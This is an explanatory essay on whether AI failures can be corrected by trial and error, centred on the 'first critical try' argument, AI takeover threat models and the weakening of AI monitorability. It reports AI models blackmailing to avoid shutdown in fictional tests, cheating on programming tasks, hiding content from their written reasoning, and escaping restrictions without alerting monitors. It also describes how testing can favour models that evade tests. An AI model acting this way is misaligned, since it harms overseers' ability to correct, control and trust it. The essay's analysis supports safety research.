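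CSET wrote this when machine learning was much less capable, and greater accuracy has since made many uses safer. The rule still makes sense because more accurate systems still make some errors, and the rule concerns how much harm errors do and whether people can learn from them. However, the rule is a better guide to where failures will be tolerable than to where repairs will succeed. Google Flu Trends had continual data and no single decision depended on it, yet the repairs failed. GPT-4o also received new data constantly from its users, and that data helped to cause the fault.

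### Legal duties to monitor and report

The EU's AI Act makes part of this cycle compulsory. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its lifetime. Under Article 73, they must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days if it has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and possible remedies, without undue delay. The Act phases these duties in, beginning with general-purpose models in August 2025.

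An order from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes that involve automated vehicles. An amended version took effect in June 2025 (Waymo, 2025), and Waymo times updates to its public safety data to match the order's reporting schedule.

These rules mostly apply to failures that have already done serious harm. A robotaxi that blocks a junction without hitting anything has not crashed, and a chatbot that flatters its users will seldom cause what the AI Act defines as a serious incident. Companies therefore decide for themselves how closely to watch for milder failures, even though these are the ones they can learn from with the least harm.

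## The argument that a highly capable system may allow no second attempt

After the San Francisco power cut and the GPT-4o update, Waymo and OpenAI still controlled their systems and could repair them. Some researchers argue that a failure of a much more capable AI system might leave nobody able to control or repair it. The best-known version of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. He wrote in 2022 that developers would have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment usually means that a system does what its developers intend, but by his much lower standard, a system would qualify if it carried out some very powerful task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people.

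### Four premises

In outline, the argument has four premises:

1. Some AI system will be the first that is able to cause irreversible harm or to prevent people from correcting it.
2. This system will work under conditions that differ from all those in which people tested earlier systems, if only because its power is new.
3. Nothing guarantees how a system will behave under untested conditions.
4. If the system fails there, nobody will be able to correct it.

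The conclusion is that developers cannot rely on iterative correction for such a failure and have to prevent it in advance.

Each premise removes something that the cycle of deploying, observing and fixing depends on. Under premise 1, people may not survive the failure, and the system may prevent the repair. Under premise 2, the same failure cannot be noticed earlier in a safe test. Under premise 3, something that needs correcting should be expected. Under premise 4, nobody will still have the means to find the cause and install a fix in time.

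There is a large, separate dispute over how far experience with weaker systems can make up for premises 2 and 3. Premises 1 and 4 raise the questions of whether any system will have such power and whether a failure would be final.

A machine can lose the ability to be corrected without being intelligent or hostile. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) gives the example of Viking 1, a NASA probe that landed on Mars in the 1970s. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.) The lander was designed to receive software updates by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect the lander's ageing battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then receive no further updates, and NASA never regained contact. Updates could fix many faults, but not a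 fault in the update system itself.

In the 2022 version of the argument, the abilities that would make an AI system dangerous enough include building microscopic machines, manipulating people, and breaking into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Another claim in that version is that restraint by one developer would only cause a delay, because five others would be able to destroy the world about two years after the leading developer could. These claims are conjectures. Premise 1 requires only one route to irreversible harm, so doubts about microscopic machines do not refute it, but its supporters still have to show that some route is realistic.

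### What makes a try critical

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, pointed out in 2024 that almost any action can count as a critical try. Someone who drinks from a bottle of water could not learn from the mistake if the water were poisoned, but nobody worries about this because it is almost certainly safe. Likewise, people could not learn from their own extinction, whatever caused it. The lack of a second chance is therefore alarming only if there is reason to think failure is reasonably likely.

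Carlsmith links the first critical try to an AI having a **decisive strategic advantage**, which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans. Until an AI has this advantage, people are safe from a takeover even if an AI attempts one, but afterwards their safety depends on what that AI does.

People might not know when that point had arrived. There might not be a single point either, because an attempt to take over would succeed with some probability. If one system had a 1% chance of success, its successor 10% and the next 60%, nothing about the systems would determine which was the first with a decisive advantage. This vagueness makes the argument harder to apply, but the danger does not depend on a sharp boundary.

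### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Carlsmith distinguishes four situations, and thinks that people have better prospects of avoiding some of them than others.

| Kind of advantage | What it means | Prospects of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from other AIs | Avoidable, if the rest of the world stays strong enough to resist any single AI |
| Coordination | A group of AIs could take over together and would be able to coordinate | Harder, but people could rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and make it difficult for them to coordinate |
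| Short-term correlation | Humans would lose power if many AIs sought it separately within a short period | Harder still, because preventing coordination is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | The same, over a long period | Easier than the short-term case, because people have time to notice and correct each attempt |

Coordination among AIs is hard to rule out because people would probably use some AIs to guard against others. Stopping a superhuman hacker may take a superhuman defender, and supervising an AI whose work nobody understands may take another AI. Together, these AIs could then have enough power to overcome everyone else. Carlsmith notes that this does not strictly follow, since the AIs may have no unmonitored way to communicate. Simpler tools that do not pursue goals could also do some of the guarding. He still thinks it likely that some group of AIs will eventually have this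 kind of advantage if development continues unabated.

AIs can also act at the same time without agreeing to. A war or natural disaster might give many of them an opportunity at once, much as one power cut stopped many of Waymo's cars. One AI's visible attempt to gain power could prompt others to try.

Spreading power among many AI systems protects against a takeover much better if the systems would fail independently. Suppose there are ten systems, each with an independent 10% chance of being willing to seize power. If any one of them could succeed alone, the probability that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all ten would have to take part, the probability that all are willing is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But companies train their systems in similar ways, so a flaw in one may be present in the others. In the extreme case, where either all ten are willing or none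 is, the probability is 10% whether a takeover needs one system or ten.

### Gradual growth

One objection to premise 1 is that AI systems are already fairly general, yet none can disempower humanity, and their abilities grow gradually. On this view, people will have many attempts at aligning AI before any one system, or all of them together, becomes more powerful than the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky answers with the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 against a German invasion. French commanders expected an army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to move troops there. In May 1940 the German army came through too quickly for that. It crossed the border one battalion after another, so the invasion was gradual in a sense, but France had no time to learn from the first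 battalions and rebuild its defences. He calls it a fallacy of composition to infer that a country can survive losing a war because it can survive losing individual battles. Similarly, a new shoe company can redesign its shoes many times, but it usually gets no second chance after running out of money.

The example shows that a gradual process can still end in a single irreversible loss, but not that such a loss is likely. A commenter on *Irretrievability* points out that Germany also had only one try and won.

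Whether gradual growth helps depends on how fast people can respond. Suppose they need a year to contain a system that has seized 1% of the world's computing power. By then it will have 4% if its share doubles every six months, but 64% if its share doubles every two months. An argument for safety based on gradual growth therefore has to include estimates of both the growth rate and the response time.

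### First try or last try

Critics also object to the name. They say that many general AI systems will exist before one is able to disempower humanity, so building that one would be better described as a last try. AI systems would also do much of the work of developing it, so it is unclear how much the try would be humanity's.

This is a good reply to the claim that the first general AI must be deadly, but Premise 1 is about the first system with a particular power, however many weaker ones came before. That system is the first critical try, and if it fails disastrously, there won't be another. If it works, developers may build a more powerful one, which is also a critical try.

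Repeated tries make the problem harder. If try number i fails with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, the probability of getting through n tries is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

A 1% risk of fatal failure on each try leaves only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred tries, as with an agent's hundred-step task. Learning from each success may lower the risk of the next try, but the risk has to fall quickly. If the risks are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability of surviving n tries is 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, that probability never falls below one half. A comment on *Irretrievability* makes the general point that, if the tries never end, the risk per try must shrink faster than 1/n to keep the chance of survival from approaching zero.

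The number of critical tries may well be finite. Another comment on *Irretrievability* predicts several, as each generation of AI helps to build the next, until one generation finds a method of alignment that works for all its successors. On this view, the early tries still have to go well, even though that is when people and AI systems understand least.

### Other irreversible risks

A further objection is that irreversibility is not unique to AI. Nobody could realistically undo electricity or the internet, and extinction is permanent whatever causes it. A reader of *Irretrievability* asks whether an asteroid, extreme global warming and genetically engineered people who turn out to be psychopaths would also be "one-shot" problems. If so, calling AI a one-shot extinction risk adds nothing to calling it an extinction risk.

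Another reader replies by distinguishing a critical try, in which the attempt itself is likely to prevent further attempts, from a time limit. If astronomers discover an asteroid early enough, people can send a mission to deflect it and, if that fails, send a better one. The danger is running out of time, since a failed mission does not itself prevent the next. Genetic engineering is closer to a critical try, because the engineered people would help decide how later generations were engineered. Yudkowsky agrees that it could allow only one try, but considers it significantly easier to get right than AI.

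This distinction gives the label its own meaning. The objection is still right that we can't judge how likely a disaster is from its irreversibility alone. Perhaps the most distinctive feature of AI is that the system might act to stop people from repairing it, whereas an asteroid does not act to avoid a second mission.

### A system with no reason to do harm

A system that could disempower humanity might have no motive to do so. A comment on *Irretrievability* argues that there is only one try at alignment if failure produces a system that schemes to seize power, but that the failure is not existential if the system games its training rewards or blunders in new situations. On this view, the debate should be about how likely failed alignment is to produce scheming.

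Carlsmith's definition allows for this, because a decisive strategic advantage is an ability that a system may never use. He adds that a danger can be uncertain without depending on anyone's skill. For example, training may never produce schemers, in which case every way of going ahead would have been safe, although nobody could have known this beforehand.

The usual reply is that very different aims can give a system the same reason to resist correction. A system that aims to prove theorems will prove fewer if somebody switches it off, and one that aims to earn money will earn less. The argument applies to systems that plan towards long-term aims, and more weakly, if at all, to systems that only complete their current task. In tests, Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down, which is some evidence that such motives can arise, although the scenarios were fictional.

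Carlsmith also argues, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, that a system's motives need only produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually receives, which is far less demanding than good conduct in every imaginable situation. But the system must still behave safely the first time it has a real opportunity to go rogue. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025).

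A system without hostile motives can still do irreversible harm. If people authorise an AI to release an engineered virus meant to protect against disease, and the design is flawed, the virus could be impossible to recall. The claim that only scheming systems are an existential danger is therefore too strong, though it is more plausible for systems that control nothing so dangerous.

### Losing the ability to correct without a decisive moment

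Premise 1 describes a particular system that becomes too powerful. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose the ability to correct AI even if capabilities never jump and no AI tries to seize power.

One argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because these systems depend on people. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. But a government also has reason to look after its citizens because it needs their taxes, labour and military service. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century.

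If AI systems take over most of this work, the dependence weakens. Firms that keep people closely involved in decisions may lose business to firms that do not. A government funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens less, much as governments funded by oil revenue can be less responsive to theirs. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order, which limits what a government can do to its population, but automated forces might remove that limit.

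Kulveit and colleagues argue that healthier institutions won't necessarily correct the others, because influence between institutions can just as easily make things worse, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both policy and public attitudes. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government pays an income to people who have lost their jobs to AI, it replaces their wages but gains power over them, at a time when it no longer depends on their taxes.

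This process would gradually undermine iterative correction. The failure would be hard to notice, because the economy might be growing and people might be getting richer. Its cause would be hard to find, because each AI could be doing exactly what its user asked. Repairs would become harder as the people who wanted them lost influence. Carlsmith's long-term correlation also unfolds slowly, but it involves AIs that seek power themselves, while this process requires only ordinary competition between firms and between states.

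The argument does more to explain how such a loss could happen than to show how likely it is. Its evidence comes mostly from history, where even the most oppressive states needed people to run them. No society's economy has been able to do without human work, so oil states are only a partial comparison. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment or political conflict might slow AI development and give people time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues expect competitive pressure to continue, but they do not show that it would outweigh such disruption.

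They also believe that people can still intervene, for example by measuring how much of the economy AI controls, taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They expect limits on AI to be mainly stopgaps, because countries that accept them may fall behind others.

### What someone who rejects a premise is committed to

Each of the four premises mixes a definition with a claim about the world.

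| Premise | True by definition | Needs evidence | What rejecting it commits someone to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A first system with this power | If any system ever has the power, one or more will be the first | That any system will have it | No AI, or group of AIs, will ever have such power, because it is unattainable or because people will always prevent it |
| 2. Untested conditions | The first system with the power has never been tested while holding it | That the difference affects behaviour | Tests can reproduce everything about the situation that matters |
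| 3. No guarantee | Test results alone do not settle behaviour elsewhere | That no reliable assumption fills the gap | Some stated assumption connects the tests to the new conditions, and there is good reason to believe it |
| 4. No correction afterwards | An irreversible loss of control cannot be reversed | That a failure would be of this kind | Failures at this level of power would be minor, or people would contain them |

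Much of the disagreement about premise 4 comes from the word "failure". If the word covers every mistake, premise 4 is false, because a system with the power to disempower humanity might also make a mistake in someone's tax return, which an accountant could correct. If it means only an irreversible use of that power, premise 4 is true by definition, but premise 3 must then use the word in the same sense. The argument then establishes that nobody can guarantee the system will not use its power in this way. Concluding that it probably will requires further evidence about its motives, its safeguards and how hard it is to control.

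Premise 1 is about any future system, so the fact that today's systems lack this power does not refute it. A person could reject it because they expect governments to ban such systems permanently, or defences to improve as fast as AI does. But even someone confident that no AI will ever be able to seize control would need to answer Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario involves no seizure.

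## Whether lessons from weaker systems carry over

Nobody can safely test how an AI system behaves once it has the power to disempower humanity, but developers can study the weaker systems that come before it. People who agree that such a system would be a critical try still disagree about how much the weaker systems reveal about it. Their dispute is over premise 2, that the system will operate under untested conditions, and premise 3, that nothing guarantees its behaviour there.

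### Learning something and learning enough

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano replies to fellow alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then. He complains that Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. Sam Marks, also an alignment researcher, commented that talk of a "first critical try" downplays trial and error on less dangerous systems.

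Yudkowsky answered criticism of this kind in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, published on 4 May 2026. He accepts that people learn from earlier attempts, as NASA did from its earlier probes, but denies that they will learn enough. One commenter compared the dispute to a painter asking whether this month's sales will cover the rent and being told that selling paintings brings in money, which does not answer the question.

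Both sides could be right about their main point, because lessons from weaker systems could help developers fix most of a powerful system's flaws and still leave a high risk of catastrophe. Suppose a powerful system has 20 flaws, each with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody fixes it. With no fixes, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If work on weaker systems removes 16 of the flaws, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, which few people would accept. Removing 19 would lower it to 10%.

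In a 2026 comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Marks restated the disagreement as a quantitative one. In Marks's view, each level of capability carries some probability of a catastrophe that people cannot recover from, and preparation with weaker AI systems can substantially change that probability. This preparation includes studying the weaker systems, making society harder to attack, and having AI do useful safety research. Its value depends on how long people have the weaker systems, how well they use that time, and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks finds nothing in the essay that settles these quantities. That criticism is fair, although Marks gives no numbers either.

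### Reasons to expect a good deal to carry over

Christiano argues that developers can keep training and correcting a system as its abilities grow, rather than having to train a weak system and then trust it after a sudden leap in intelligence. Training also rewards systems for doing impressive things, which works against hiding abilities. A system with an alarming ability should therefore have predecessors with slightly less alarming ones. Researchers can study deception in those predecessors, and AI may speed up alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

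Gradual progress makes surprises less likely but does not rule them out. When Dünkel and colleagues gradually made photographs more cartoon-like, many image classifiers failed abruptly at about the same point. A language model's behaviour could also change suddenly when, for example, it becomes able to distinguish tests from real use.

Carlsmith notes that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time by working in safer settings that are similar enough to teach them what they need. His example is the Moon landing. Two months before it, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface and returned, leaving the final descent and landing for Apollo 11. Carlsmith treats whether AI developers can find similar enough settings as a separate question.

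Christiano concedes that companies may be able to build valuable products without solving alignment. In most fields, when a product does not work, engineers have to find out why. An AI system could work well enough to sell and still have a flaw that matters only once the system is much more powerful. Developers would then have to rely on careful reasoning much more than usual. Christiano thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder scientifically.

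### Catching and fixing flaws in early systems

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes a plan for deliberate trial and error. Developers train a model, then use several largely independent methods to check it for signs of misalignment. If they find any, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. They continue to monitor the model after release.

The plan applies to early systems that match human experts in some important fields. It assumes that a few rounds will usually produce a model with no remaining warning signs, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned.

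The second assumption depends on more than the quality of the tests. Suppose each attempt produces an aligned model with probability a, the tests catch a misaligned model with probability c, and they never reject an aligned one. If the developers repeat the process until a model passes, then

P(the model that passes is misaligned) = (1 − a)(1 − c) / [a + (1 − a)(1 − c)]

| Attempts that produce an aligned model | Misaligned models that the tests catch | Average attempts until one passes | Chance that the passing model is misaligned |
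|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.3 | 33% |
| 10% | 90% | 5.3 | 47% |
| 10% | 99% | 9.2 | 8% |

Tests that catch 90% of misaligned models are fairly reassuring if half of all attempts to train an aligned model succeed. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, a model that passes is almost as likely to be misaligned as aligned. Two people who agree about how good the tests are can therefore disagree about whether to trust a model that passes, because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

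Using several methods helps most when they miss different things. Six tests that each miss half of all misaligned models would together miss only 1 in 64 if their misses were independent, but would still miss half if they all missed the same models.

The calculation also assumes that c stays constant, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may not. Each round of testing and retraining somewhat favors models that evade the tests. Developers with many excellent and varied tests might be able to repeat the cycle thousands of times without much harm, but if they have only two or three tests, a handful of rounds could be too many. Developers may also find a flaw without being able to fix it completely. Tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 revealed signs of cheating on programming tasks, and changes to the training only partly corrected the problem.

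Anthropic expects both assumptions to weaken for systems that reason much better than people. Existing training methods may stop working, and a system might evade the tests in ways no human tester had imagined. Anthropic hopes that early systems will by then be doing much of the safety research. The plan therefore depends on those systems being trustworthy enough to help develop better methods, but not on today's methods working on every later system.

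### Flaws that repeated testing can hide

The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that trial and error can make a problem harder to see. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some faults but stop the program from reporting others, so the dashboard improves while customers keep having the same trouble.

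Wentworth sees the same danger in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. Raters consistently overlook some kinds of mistake, so training can favour them. This selection works even on a weak model that isn't scheming. The GPT-4o update, in which user ratings contributed to flattery, is a mild example. But users noticed the flattery within days, so training on people's approval does not hide every fault it creates.

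Some problems go unnoticed because nobody knows what to look for or because the harm takes too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but laboratory engine tests could not show how decades of exposure would harm people. Similarly, a model could pass every short test and still cause harm that appears only after years of wide use.

Wentworth argues that humanity has survived organisations' long habit of hiding their problems because it was hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century technology. He concludes that research should concentrate on the cases where trial and error fails, because people will probably survive the others anyway. This divides the two kinds of case too sharply. Feedback can be slow or incomplete and still be useful, and researchers can sometimes turn a problem that is hard to test into one that is easier to test.

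*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) takes the pessimistic argument further. A corrigible system does not resist correction. Some researchers hope that a nearly corrigible system will help its developers make it more corrigible, much as a ball in a bowl rolls towards the bottom. The essay predicts instead that developers will quickly fix every problem they can detect and then have nothing left to guide them.

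Its analogy is a new kind of cargo ship that engineers can test only on a lake. They can repair leaks and reduce drag until the ship passes every trial. They then have to make sure it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, so they calculate the largest forces waves could produce, test each component's strength separately, and add a margin for rust and human error. Someone who fixed only what went wrong on the lake would probably build an unsafe ship.

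AI developers cannot yet make comparable calculations, because they know little about how a change in training affects behaviour in conditions far from those seen in training. The easiest way to repair a visible fault is to add training examples that correct it. This may remove the cause of the fault or only teach the model to pass the test. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments with Claude, some training carried over to new situations and some only improved test scores.

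The author considers failure almost certain if developers rely on trial and error. This confidence comes partly from imagining flaws that would be invisible during development, and the author admits that a creative person could overestimate the risk this way. A commenter asked why a system could not notice the early stages of a problem and alert its developers. The author agreed that this was possible but expected many problems to develop too quickly. But people often take months or years to abandon a habit or a religion, as another commenter observed, so an AI system would not necessarily change its mind all at once.

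### What spacecraft engineers could and could not rehearse

Yudkowsky's essay uses NASA's Mars Observer to show how a mission can fail despite good science and careful preparation. The $813 million probe left Earth in September 1992. It stopped communicating after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best available explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted.

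Engineers could simulate the forces of launch and run the equipment in a vacuum chamber, but they could not reproduce the eleven months of weightlessness during which the vapours slowly built up. They knew the relevant laws of physics and had experience from earlier probes, but they could not tell from either that this combination of parts would fail.

Other probes have had serious faults and survived. When Galileo's main antenna failed to open on the way to Jupiter in 1991, engineers reprogrammed the probe to compress its data and use a smaller antenna. In 2024 they restored Voyager 1, about 24 billion kilometres away, by moving software out of a damaged part of its memory. Both probes could still receive commands, but Viking 1 could not after its faulty update, so nobody could repair it. For AI, the corresponding condition is that people can still change or stop the system after it fails.

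In some ways AI developers have an easier task than spacecraft engineers. They can run the same model millions of times, keep old versions, and read every number inside it, whereas NASA could not launch a thousand copies of Mars Observer to measure how often they failed. But these advantages apply mainly to conditions that the developers can set up.

In other ways the task is harder. Engineers understand valves and fuel far better than anyone understands the numbers inside a language model. An AI system, unlike a valve, may also behave differently when it is being tested. Yudkowsky compares this to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars. Seeing how they handle ten dollars provides little evidence, because a thief could see that ten dollars is not worth stealing. Similarly, an AI system that knows it cannot seize power has a reason to behave well that will disappear once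 it can.

The spacecraft comparison supports premises 2 and 3, since careful testing missed an important condition. It does not show how often AI systems will fail at the critical step, because some probes succeed on their first mission and AI systems differ from spacecraft in ways that could make failure either more or less likely.

### Making the untested step smaller

Steam power illustrates how an easy problem can still be dangerous. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and in 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle. It had no brakes, which pumps had never needed, and he allegedly drove it into a wall. The need for brakes is easy to see once a vehicle has failed to stop. An AI system's fatal flaw might be just as easy to fix after one failure, if its developers could try again. So even someone who expects alignment to be fairly easy has reason to worry about the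 lack of a second chance.

A position between the optimists and the pessimists is that every technical plan has to extrapolate. Theories about superintelligence come from people who have never observed one, and experiments use systems that are not yet superintelligent. Developers can reduce the uncertainty with more theory or experiments, but they can also reduce how far they have to extrapolate.

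Suppose one company makes a model 16 times as capable, by some measure, before testing it again, while another tests after each doubling. The second company has four chances to notice trouble instead of one. It could also test a model that is superhuman in one field before giving it money, tools or broad access to computers. Smaller steps help only if the tests are good and the company takes time to act on the results, which may let less careful rivals get ahead. How much competition eases therefore partly determines whether companies can follow Christiano's gradual path.

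### Whether failures stay visible

All this assumes that people can see what goes wrong in weaker systems. Developers often have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls a system monitorable to the extent that people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces the institute's May 2026 report, which draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how such oversight could deteriorate.

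By December, the institute had evidence from its own tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes the main results. Without writing out a solution, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous limit among the models tested was about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better at following instructions to leave specified content out of their written reasoning, although they struggled to do so throughout very long texts. In simulated environments, recent models more often escaped weak restrictions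 without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. The monitor still caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated steps.

These tests do not measure how often models evade monitoring in ordinary use. The researchers told the models what to do, and the model with the highest rate of undetected escapes was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own. NASA's engineers did not have to consider whether a valve would behave differently when monitored, but the report found that models sometimes do.

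The findings are evidence against the assumption that each new model will be as easy to examine as the last. But tests can still detect some failures. The institute discovered the trend by testing models before release, and OpenAI's own tests found enough dishonesty in GPT-6.1 Astra to stop its launch.

A record of detected failures can make testing look better than it is. *Putting up Bumpers* reported in 2025 that Anthropic had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing could not have caught. But Anthropic would not have seen a flaw that escaped every test and had not yet caused harm.

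### Findings that would move each side

The most direct test of transfer would be to choose a safety method using weaker models, predict how well it will work on the next generation, and then measure the result without adjusting the method. If such predictions repeatedly proved accurate, that would be strong evidence for Christiano's and Marks's view, especially if each new model was much more capable than the last. Repeated failure would support the view that lessons from weaker systems stop applying to stronger ones.

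There may be too few generations of systems to establish the method's reliability from its track record alone. Even ten correct forecasts in a row would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, and this calculation assumes that the generations are independent trials. To justify more confidence, researchers would need to understand why the method works, as shipbuilders use the strength of each component to predict how a ship will withstand a storm they have never seen.

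To help measure how well testing detects flaws, one team can train a model with a hidden flaw and another can try to find it without knowing what it is. If testers find fewer of these flaws as models improve, optimists should lower their estimate of how much testing reveals. A high success rate is more ambiguous because, as Anthropic notes, there are many possible misaligned models and a team can build only a few of them.

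Pessimists should become more hopeful if repairs consistently reduce misconduct in situations that developers did not use when designing the repairs. Evidence about a model's internals could matter even more. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* says the problem would become tractable, though still hard, if researchers could reliably read an AI system's beliefs and desires and verify that these actually guide its behaviour.
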